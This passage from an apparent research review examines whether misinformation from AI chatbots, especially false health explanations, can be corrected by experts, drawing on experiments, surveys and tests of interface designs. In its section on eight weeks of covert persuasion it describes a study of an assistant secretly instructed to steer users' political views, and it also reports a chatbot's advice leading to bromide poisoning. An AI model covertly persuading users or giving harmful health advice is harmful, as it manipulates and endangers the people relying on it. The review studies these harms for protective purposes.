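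The tests that compared each group with the control group provide an estimate of how much influence remained. Their *F* statistic measures the size of a difference relative to chance variation. When groups are about the same size, as they were here, the square root of *F* is roughly proportional to the difference. The estimated share of influence remaining after the debunking is therefore √12.05 / √37.51 = 3.47 / 6.12, or 0.57.

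| Countermeasure | Experiment | *F*, compared with control | Estimated share of influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.7 | 100% |
| Disclaimer | 1 | 16.7 | 90% |
| Inoculation (174 words) | 1 | 16.5 | 89% |
| None | 2 | 37.5 | 100% |
| Inoculation (301 words) | 2 | 18.4 | 70% |
| Debunking (77 words) | 2 | 12.1 | 57% |
| Inoculation and debunking | 2 | 2.2 | 24% |

The last column is estimated from the test statistics rather than from group averages, which would give the shares directly, and it is imprecise. Even if the article's full effect were known exactly, the 57% could be anything from about 25% to 89%, and the 24% anything from slightly below zero to about 56%. It is safer to conclude that the combination removed most of the article's influence than that it removed all of it. Spearing and colleagues conclude that it removed all of it, because the combined group did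 not differ significantly from the control group, but their analysis found the data only about twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

The disclaimer did not significantly lower trust in AI or reliance on the article, and for reliance the data favored no effect by almost six to one. The inoculations lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article in either experiment.

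Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become suspicious of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. The warning may instead have been too general, because it described mistakes that AI systems make without showing that this article contained any. A patient who reads that chatbots sometimes make mistakes may likewise assume that hers was right about reflux. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was much less able to persuade people who had seen which of its answers were wrong.

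Some readers saw the misleading article under ChatGPT's name and others saw it under a human name, "Alex Kennedy". It influenced both groups similarly. This is further evidence that an AI label has little effect on how persuasive a false explanation is, at least when the human author is a stranger. But only readers of the ChatGPT version received a warning or correction, so the experiments cannot show whether the text would have been easier to correct if readers had thought a human wrote it.

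### Why one correction did so much more

The retained share was about −0.4 after Costello and colleagues' correction and about 0.6 after Spearing and colleagues' debunking. The corrections differed in how detailed and how long they were, whether people could reply, and how much people learned about the deception. The studies also used different topics and questions.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts*, removing facts and reasoned arguments from a conversation with a chatbot cut the conversation's effect from 10.9 points to 3.8. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be as low as 58% or slightly above 100%.

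The chance to reply therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap between the two corrections. Answering the specific claims looks more important, because the successful correction supplied its facts that way. The 77-word correction contained some reasons, but a reader who had been impressed by an invented professor's statistics learned only that the evidence was "largely incorrect".

Halving the chatbot's side of the conversation in *Just the Facts*, to 588 words, did not detectably weaken the effect, although the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, 588 words take four minutes to say and 77 words take half a minute. A doctor with ten minutes has time for a correction closer to the successful kind, if she knows which claims to answer.

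The studies measured belief differently, which probably widened the gap. Costello and colleagues asked about the statement that the correction had just targeted. Spearing and colleagues asked what people would infer about policy, such as whether lower company taxes would benefit all of society. Van Huijstee and colleagues found that a correction reduces belief in a claim more than it reduces inferences from it, so Spearing's questions were a harder test. People can also accept that an article was misleading and still favor lower taxes for other reasons.

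Economic policy is also tied to people's political views, which can limit how well a correction works. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. When the researchers described the fact-checker as 67% accurate, people kept believing the claim more if it suited their existing views. Describing it as 97% accurate weakened this pattern. Many of the theories that Costello and colleagues studied were also political, but participants had chosen ones they were unsure about, so fewer of them would have had firm views to protect.

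The patient had no firm view about her chest before she asked the chatbot, so she is more like the people in the conspiracy experiments. The correction she gets could resemble either one. A doctor who says only that the diagnosis is wrong and that she needs tests gives even less detail than the 77 words did.

### A chatbot called Dr. Kerry

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested a situation closer to that of an expert correcting a chatbot. They had 120 people make small talk with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which then falsely told them either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from a web page, from Drew itself, or from a second chatbot presented as an expert called Dr. Kerry.

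| Who gave the correction | Drop in belief (seven-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterward (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise afterward (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections lowered belief substantially, and the differences between them could be due to chance. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for any one correction. It is unknown how much of Drew's effect on belief remained after correction, because participants first rated the false statement after Drew had made it. Both statements are also common misconceptions, which many participants probably believed already.

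The corrections had a clearer effect on trust in Drew. People trusted Drew less when someone else pointed out the error than when Drew did. One participant who heard from Dr. Kerry concluded that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie. If real experts have the same effect, a doctor's correction could make a patient less likely to rely on the chatbot next time, while a chatbot that admits its own mistake would keep most of its appeal.

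Sen and Lee also tested whether a bond with the chatbot affected the correction. When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more (*r* = 0.38). When Dr. Kerry gave the correction, there was almost no relation (*r* = −0.12, which could easily be due to chance). If attachment to a chatbot made people resist correction by outside experts, those who had confided in Drew most should have changed their minds least after hearing from Dr. Kerry, and there is little sign of this. But 15 minutes of conversation about favorite dishes creates a much weaker bond than months of daily use.

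### Human experts and later corrections

No published experiment appears to have tested a human expert correcting a belief that an AI had produced, or a correction given days after the AI produced the belief. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, describe a planned experiment in which 180 people will answer true-or-false questions, then see conflicting answers from an AI and a human. This will show which source people side with when they see both together, but not whether a doctor can correct a patient whom a chatbot has already convinced.

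*Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* reports an experiment in Peru on beliefs that had not come from a chatbot. People who received a tailored correction rated the physician as more competent and trustworthy, and agreed with the physician more, than those in the comparison group. This suggests that a doctor who answers a patient's own reasons can contradict her without damaging the relationship.

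The expert may also have absorbed the AI's mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, despite evidence that contradicted the classification. Their attitudes toward AI and opinions of its reliability made no difference. A patient's doctor has an advantage if she forms her own view before hearing what the chatbot said.

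Delay could help the doctor, because some of the chatbot's effect would fade overnight without any correction. But Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when they come later, and by the next day the patient may remember the conclusion better than the claims that led to it, which would make each claim harder to rebut. Costello and colleagues took their last rating immediately after the correction, so it is unknown whether the conspiracy beliefs stayed below baseline or partly returned, as beliefs in false headlines did in Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments.

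Ethics helps explain why these experiments are missing. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled before they left the study. Spearing and colleagues chose economics partly to avoid exposing anyone to harmful misinformation about health. An experiment that matched the patient's case would have to send people home for the night with a false explanation of a symptom, and if the symptom were real, some of them might not see a doctor in time.

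## Evidence from ordinary use: field experiments, interviews, surveys and cases

Researchers cannot ethically give people wrong explanations of their symptoms deliberately, but chatbots sometimes give them in ordinary use. Interviews, surveys and case reports can show what people do after they consult AI on their own. Studies of ordinary use can also check whether people see an AI's explanation at all, which most of the experiments took for granted. Experimenters chose the subject and paid people to read about it or discuss it, whereas people in daily life decide what to ask and whether to see an expert afterward.

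### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to measure persuasion in everyday use. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fit naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 used the assistant without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation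 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

| | Covert persuasion over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical length of the AI's case, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

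The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. One reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once.

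The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or a little over two conversations per person. At 54 words per mention, that came to roughly 120 words per person over eight weeks, little more than half of what people saw in the single open conversation.

The low dose does not fully explain the result. The estimated effect on people whom the covert arguments actually reached was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

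Timing may also have mattered, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for basic income in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. These people may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the ordinary fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed over a month.

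The same assistant could persuade people when the subject did come up. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with it, and told it to give some of them a favorable picture and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

The patient in the invented case resembles these people more than those in the covert group, because she raised the subject herself and the whole conversation was about it. The experiment is therefore reassuring about assistants that slip in opinions nobody asked for, but much less reassuring about explanations people request. It also did not include a correction. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but canceled it because the covert effect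 was so small.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But this assistant always argued against their existing view. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased, so people might not notice when an assistant pushes them further in a direction they already favor.

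### What patients do when a doctor disagrees

Ding and Wang asked their 48 interviewees what they did when a doctor's advice differed from an AI's. Disagreements were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI. Most were about wording, the choice of medicine, cost or treatment preferences, and people usually asked questions or saw another doctor. The interviewees seem to have kept more confidence in their doctors than the participants in the "Dr. Alex" experiment, who doubted the doctor when an AI assistant disagreed.

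Ding and Wang describe only one substantial disagreement, the shingles case. The first physician looked for another cause, but a second supported the AI's suggestion. The participant kept seeking medical confirmation instead of simply siding with the AI, and lost trust in the first physician only after hearing from the second. We can't tell from this case what the participant would have believed if both physicians had rejected the AI's explanation.

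Participants tended to trust the doctor more when the AI's answer matched the doctor's. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. A physician thought recent meals were a likelier cause, and the participant found this diagnosis easier to accept because it matched the AI's answer.

Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the past six months. Those who said AI assessments matched their doctors' judgments reported more trust in physicians (*r* = 0.44), as did those who said AI helped them understand their doctors' reasoning (*r* = 0.46).

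These correlations are weak evidence that AI increases trust. All the main measures in the survey were correlated with one another, from 0.44 to 0.63, which could happen if some people give high ratings to everything. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, health or anything else that might affect both answers. The AI consultation and the doctor's appointment could also concern different illnesses. The survey had no questions about specific disagreements, so their findings about disagreement come entirely from the interviews.

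Two thirds of the interviewees were between 18 and 25, and only one was over 40. Older patients with serious illnesses may have more at stake in a disagreement and longer relationships with their doctors. The interviewees also volunteered through social media and described their behavior from memory. Someone who stubbornly ignored a doctor might remember it as asking for a second opinion, and someone who never saw a doctor would not know there was anything to disagree about.

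Many interviewees did not tell their doctors that they had consulted AI. One was "worried he'd think I didn't trust him". This could make correction harder, because a doctor who doesn't know that a patient has consulted a chatbot can't ask what it said. The patient's doctor might explain that the burning could come from her heart without learning that the chatbot had already explained away its link to climbing stairs.

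The interviewees who told their doctors about using AI generally said that the doctors responded well and explained more. Patients may have no good reason to hide their AI use, although those with approachable doctors were probably the most willing to mention it.

### Help at night and after the appointment

A chatbot's availability determines who explains a symptom first, though it has little to do with how convincing the chatbot is. Ding and Wang's interviewees often turned to AI when symptoms appeared at night or when they were alone. Others could not easily leave work, lived far from a hospital, or wanted to avoid long waits, high costs or an embarrassing conversation.

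Surveys in the United States have found similar reasons. In Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 28% of all adults used chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because of the low cost, and 18% to get information about things they were uncomfortable discussing. People could give several reasons. Among the recent users in West Health's figures, 27% had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, 21% had no time to make an appointment, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

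In the same survey, as Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a medical journal commentary that attributes patients' reliance on chatbots more to a failure of access to care than to a preference for technology.

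Speed seems to be a particular attraction of AI. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said speed was a major reason, compared with 35% of people who used social media for health in a later KFF poll. Cost and lack of a regular provider mattered about equally to both groups.

AI's availability can help a wrong explanation survive most simply when the user never takes it to an expert. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the others probably had minor complaints or good advice, but if the AI was wrong, no professional had a chance to tell them. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so more than half of the young users did not see a provider afterward. These people may have been willing to accept a correction.

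AI can also prompt people to see a doctor sooner. Some of Ding and Wang's interviewees who tended to put off medical care said AI had persuaded them to go. One had expected a problem to clear up by itself until an AI warned that it "shouldn't be delayed". *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. Whether this helps or harms her depends on how good the answers are.

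People can also return to the chatbot after the appointment. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 59% of recent users had turned to AI because they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they like to do it afterward. Using AI afterward could help the doctor. Ding and Wang's interviewees used it to make sense of brief or technical explanations, and some became less suspicious that their doctors were overprescribing.

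But the chatbot could also undo the correction. In the worked example with ten claims, the patient left her appointment 61% sure that she had reflux (odds of 1.59). Suppose she asks the chatbot again that night, it repeats its argument, and she gives this as much weight as the doctor's opinion. Her odds triple to 4.77, which returns her to 83%, where she was before the doctor gave an opinion. If the chatbot instead agrees with the doctor, and she gives that the same weight, she ends at 35%.

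A repeated answer contains no new evidence, so she should ignore it. That may be hard, because people find repeated claims more believable, and she can ask the chatbot every night but may see the doctor only once. What she types could also matter. If she mentions only another heavy dinner, there is no good reason for the chatbot's answer to change, as there would be if she mentioned that the doctor suspects her heart.

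This is mostly conjecture. No published experiment appears to have varied when or how often people could consult an AI and then measured how readily they accepted an expert's correction. The surveys show that people value availability, but not that it makes them harder to correct.

### Whom people say they trust

If chatbots were displacing doctors in people's minds, trust surveys should show some sign of it. In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked 5,111 American adults to rate the health information they got from each source they used. The table gives the percentage of each source's users who chose "extremely" or "very".

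| | Health care providers | AI chatbots | Major health websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 18% | 48% |
| Easy to understand | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| Convenient to get | 49% | 48% | 59% |
| Personalized | 52% | 23% | 10% |

Doctors and other providers scored at least as well as chatbots on every measure, even convenience. Chatbots scored much lower for accuracy than health websites, which are often the source of chatbots' answers. Of chatbot users, 47% found the information not too or not at all personalized, although a chatbot can use any detail the user types in. Perhaps many users ask short, general questions.

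Nearly everyone gets some health information from providers, but 59% of adults never get any from chatbots. The people who rated chatbots had therefore mostly chosen to use them and probably thought better of them than the average American does, which makes the low accuracy rating they gave more striking.

Other surveys suggest much higher trust, mainly because they ask different questions. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. In Raynes and Maese's survey, which offered a neutral answer, 33% of recent users trusted AI's accuracy and another 33% were neutral. Most chatbot users in Pasquini and colleagues' survey called the information "somewhat accurate", and the 18% in the table excludes them. The typical user seems to find chatbots fairly reliable but not to have great confidence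 in them.

Trust was far lower among people who had not asked AI about their physical health, at 18% in KFF's poll. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. Some people also get AI answers without looking for them. In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 79% of adults said they were likely to look online for answers about a symptom or condition. Nearly two thirds of that group had seen AI-generated responses, which most considered reliable.

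O'Reilly (2026), in *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders*, describes a later Annenberg poll in which the vast majority still trusted public health information from their primary care physicians. Doctors also rated well outside the United States. In Ding and Wang's survey, physicians averaged 3.82 out of 5 as a source of health information, compared with 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines. The gap between doctors and chatbots was much smaller than in Pasquini and colleagues' survey, but everyone in Ding and Wang's sample had used AI to interpret symptoms.

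*Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure through online support groups in Saudi Arabia. About 45% agreed that they trusted a chatbot's medical information, but 67% were comfortable relying on it alongside professional care. People who use a chatbot this way still have a professional who can correct it.

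None of these surveys asked people whom they would believe if a chatbot and their doctor disagreed. Pasquini and colleagues came closest, finding that 54% of adults had at least some difficulty knowing what to trust when they met conflicting health information. But their question was about conflicting information in general, so the conflict could have been between two news stories.

Whether people trust an AI's explanation over an expert's correction probably depends on what the disagreement is about. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a survey of 1,000 adults, 63% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, and 51% would trust only a human to interpret lab results or health records. Only 32% said the same of dietary advice. Even where people accept AI, they may want a professional to supervise it. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions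 tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but their acceptance depended on human oversight.

Another KFF poll found that people who used AI or social media at least weekly for health information were more likely to believe common myths about vaccines. This doesn't show that chatbots spread the myths, because people who already doubt vaccines may seek out other sources. The poll also found that people without a trusted health care provider were more likely to believe the myths. For some of them, the main problem may be that they had no expert they would listen to, rather than that an expert failed to correct them.

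### Following advice without much trust

People can act on AI advice without trusting it very much. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, point out that people may consider an AI tool untrustworthy and still follow its advice. This would help explain why some recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey had skipped a medical visit because of what AI told them, although very few strongly trusted its accuracy. Someone who is only moderately convinced that a symptom is harmless may still skip an expensive appointment.

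In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, British adults discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o, and about three quarters of them later reported following its advice. Because participants discussed their own problems, the study was closer to ordinary life than one that asks people to rate headlines. But it relied on self-reports, and some participants may already have been planning to do what the chatbot advised. No expert advised against the chatbot's recommendations, so the study shows that people were willing to take its advice, but not whether they would have resisted correction.

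### A case of bromide poisoning

Kopka and colleagues recount the best-known example of harm from following a chatbot's advice. A ChatGPT user went to the hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on how to eat less salt. Bromide is a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt and is poisonous in large amounts.

This one case shows that a person can follow a chatbot's dietary advice far enough to need hospital treatment, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, so someone who asks how to eat less salt and gets a sensible answer won't appear in a case report. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many people asked similar questions, what they were told and what they did.

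The case also can't show how much the chatbot contributed. The person might have found the same idea on a web page, or might have misread an answer that wasn't about food. Settling this would require at least the full conversation, including any warnings.

The bromide case is also not evidence that AI explanations resist expert correction, because the harm came before a doctor could explain the danger. It more closely resembles the cases of people in KFF's poll who asked AI and never followed up. Few people would think to ask a doctor before changing what they put on their food, and in Verasight's survey, fewer people insisted on a human for dietary advice than for any other task.

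## Tests of designs that make correction easier

When someone acts on a chatbot's mistake without asking an expert, the only protection is whatever the developer has built into the answer or the conversation. Researchers have tested several such protections. Most of the experiments counted how many people accepted a wrong answer but did not have an expert then correct those people. A design can lower that number and still leave the remaining mistaken beliefs as hard to correct as before, or harder.

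### Links beside the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

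| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. They also raised agreement with right answers, so they did more than make people suspicious. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test.

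These links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some that chatbots provide, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

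Links also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong, average confidence in the final answer was 4.92 out of 7 after a bare answer and 5.43 after an answer with links. Some of this confidence was justified, since more people got the question right, but 68% still agreed with Theta. If those people also became more confident, the links might have made them harder for an expert to correct. One participant called missing links a "red flag", so links may reassure even people who never open them.

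The last column shows that people who had read an explanation were also much less likely to want to ask anything further. The patient in the invented case did ask about the stairs, the point that mattered most, but many people might have stopped at the first answer.

### Explanations that readers can check

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

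Kim and colleagues recommend that developers have chatbots look for contradictions in their own answers and highlight them, but they did not test this. Relying on users to find mistakes by questioning the chatbot may not work well. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

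Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. Those who saw explanations still failed to recover from just over half of the AI's mistakes.

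The difference may come from how easily a reader can check the reasoning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, while a description of the patient's symptom does not.

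### Saying "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but").

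| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

People answered significantly more accurately when the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") helped less, and its effect could be due to chance. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid it. People without any AI did at least as well as those who used one, but the AI was right only half the time, and a more accurate one would have helped more.

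The researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it did not. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. People in the group that never saw any doubt answered correctly 33.0% of the time when the AI was wrong, so doubt about some answers may have made people warier of the others.

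A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more than one that expressed doubt at random. Expressing doubt about every answer would probably help less, because the doubt would become a disclaimer. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had little effect in Spearing and colleagues' experiment.

The exact words an answer uses to express confidence greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase, and small differences between phrases mean little.

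Visual displays of an AI's uncertainty have worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 Americans answer medical questions using the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

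None of the displays made people more accurate. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With the scores for each step, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores also lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, which might make them more willing to listen to an expert. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models often overestimate how likely they are to be right, so more accurate scores might have helped.

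### Deciding before the answer appears

Some designs, called cognitive forcing, try to make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, using photographs of meals. The 199 people in the final sample had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.

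The researchers tested three forcing designs, in which people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. They compared these with designs that showed the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, people picked its ingredient 48% of the time under the forcing designs and 64% of the time when the suggestion appeared immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time under the forcing designs and 8% of the time under the others. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so choosing first had no clear advantage over a short wait.

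Forcing only partly offset the harm from the AI's mistakes. People with no AI still did better on the same photographs, finding the right ingredient in 49% of them. Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. The 19-point gain on the quarter of photographs where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so people probably did about five points worse on the rest, where the AI was right.

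People also found the forcing designs more complicated, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the people who liked and trusted it most tended to do worst. A company that chose its design based on user preference could easily choose a less protective one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some of which contained errors, for writing tasks. People who first had to identify the assumptions behind a plan accepted faulty drafts less often than people who had to imagine changing one of its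 steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who did neither exercise.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the results reversed. The group that had identified assumptions went from most accurate to least accurate, and the tasks people had found hardest became the easiest. The researchers may have coded the outcome backward in this analysis. If so, the adjusted figures would favor the assumptions exercise over no exercise, but until someone checks, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

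Forcing may work least well when people most need it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people short of time or mental capacity may accept an AI's output without checking it. Someone with a burning chest late at night may not want to complete an exercise before seeing an answer.

Committing to an answer first could even make a later correction harder, as writing out an explanation may have done for the students in Anderson and colleagues' study. If the patient had typed that her dinner was probably to blame and the chatbot had agreed, the doctor would have had to correct a theory she considered her own. Asking her for two possible causes might avoid this, since she would not have to defend either, but none of these experiments tried it.

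### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot can also ask people to examine a belief without telling them what to think. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, borrowed the idea from street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something. Their sample of 2,036 Americans included people who leaned toward a conspiracy theory. A chatbot asked some of these people about their reasons for believing it and then about their doubts, without offering any facts. Others wrote down either their reasons or their doubts.

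Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them could be due to chance. But everyone started above the midpoint of the scale, and no group rated the theory twice without reflecting on it. Some of the drop may therefore be regression to the mean, as in Corbett and Tangen's comparison group.

People in another group wrote down doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell by about as much. Reflection may therefore weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. A patient who learned to doubt the reflux explanation this way might also doubt her doctor's better one. Meyer and colleagues measured belief only immediately afterward. They found no significant change among the people most inclined to see conspiracies.

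In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to make people more open to correction in general. Intellectual humility means recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong and need revising. Half of the 400 participants talked with a chatbot that explained the idea, asked questions about it and had them think of situations where it would help. The rest had an unrelated conversation of similar length.

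Humility scores rose by 0.19 points more in the first group on a seven-point scale. This difference is only about 3% of the scale's range, but it was the same 14 days later. About 14.5% of that group improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of the others. The scores came from a questionnaire about humility, so people who had just discussed its benefits may have learned which answers sounded humble. Nobody tested whether the first group became more willing to give up a false belief when an expert corrected it.

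### Correcting a belief or building the skill to judge

A chatbot that gives people the right answer can correct a belief quickly, but it may also take away the practice they need to judge the next claim themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

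Conversations with the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. Before the study, the researchers had removed the items that the AI misjudged, so a chatbot that made mistakes would have helped less.

| Judgments made | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Alone, before using the AI | −6.8 points (not significant) |
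| Alone, right after using the AI | −15.3 points |

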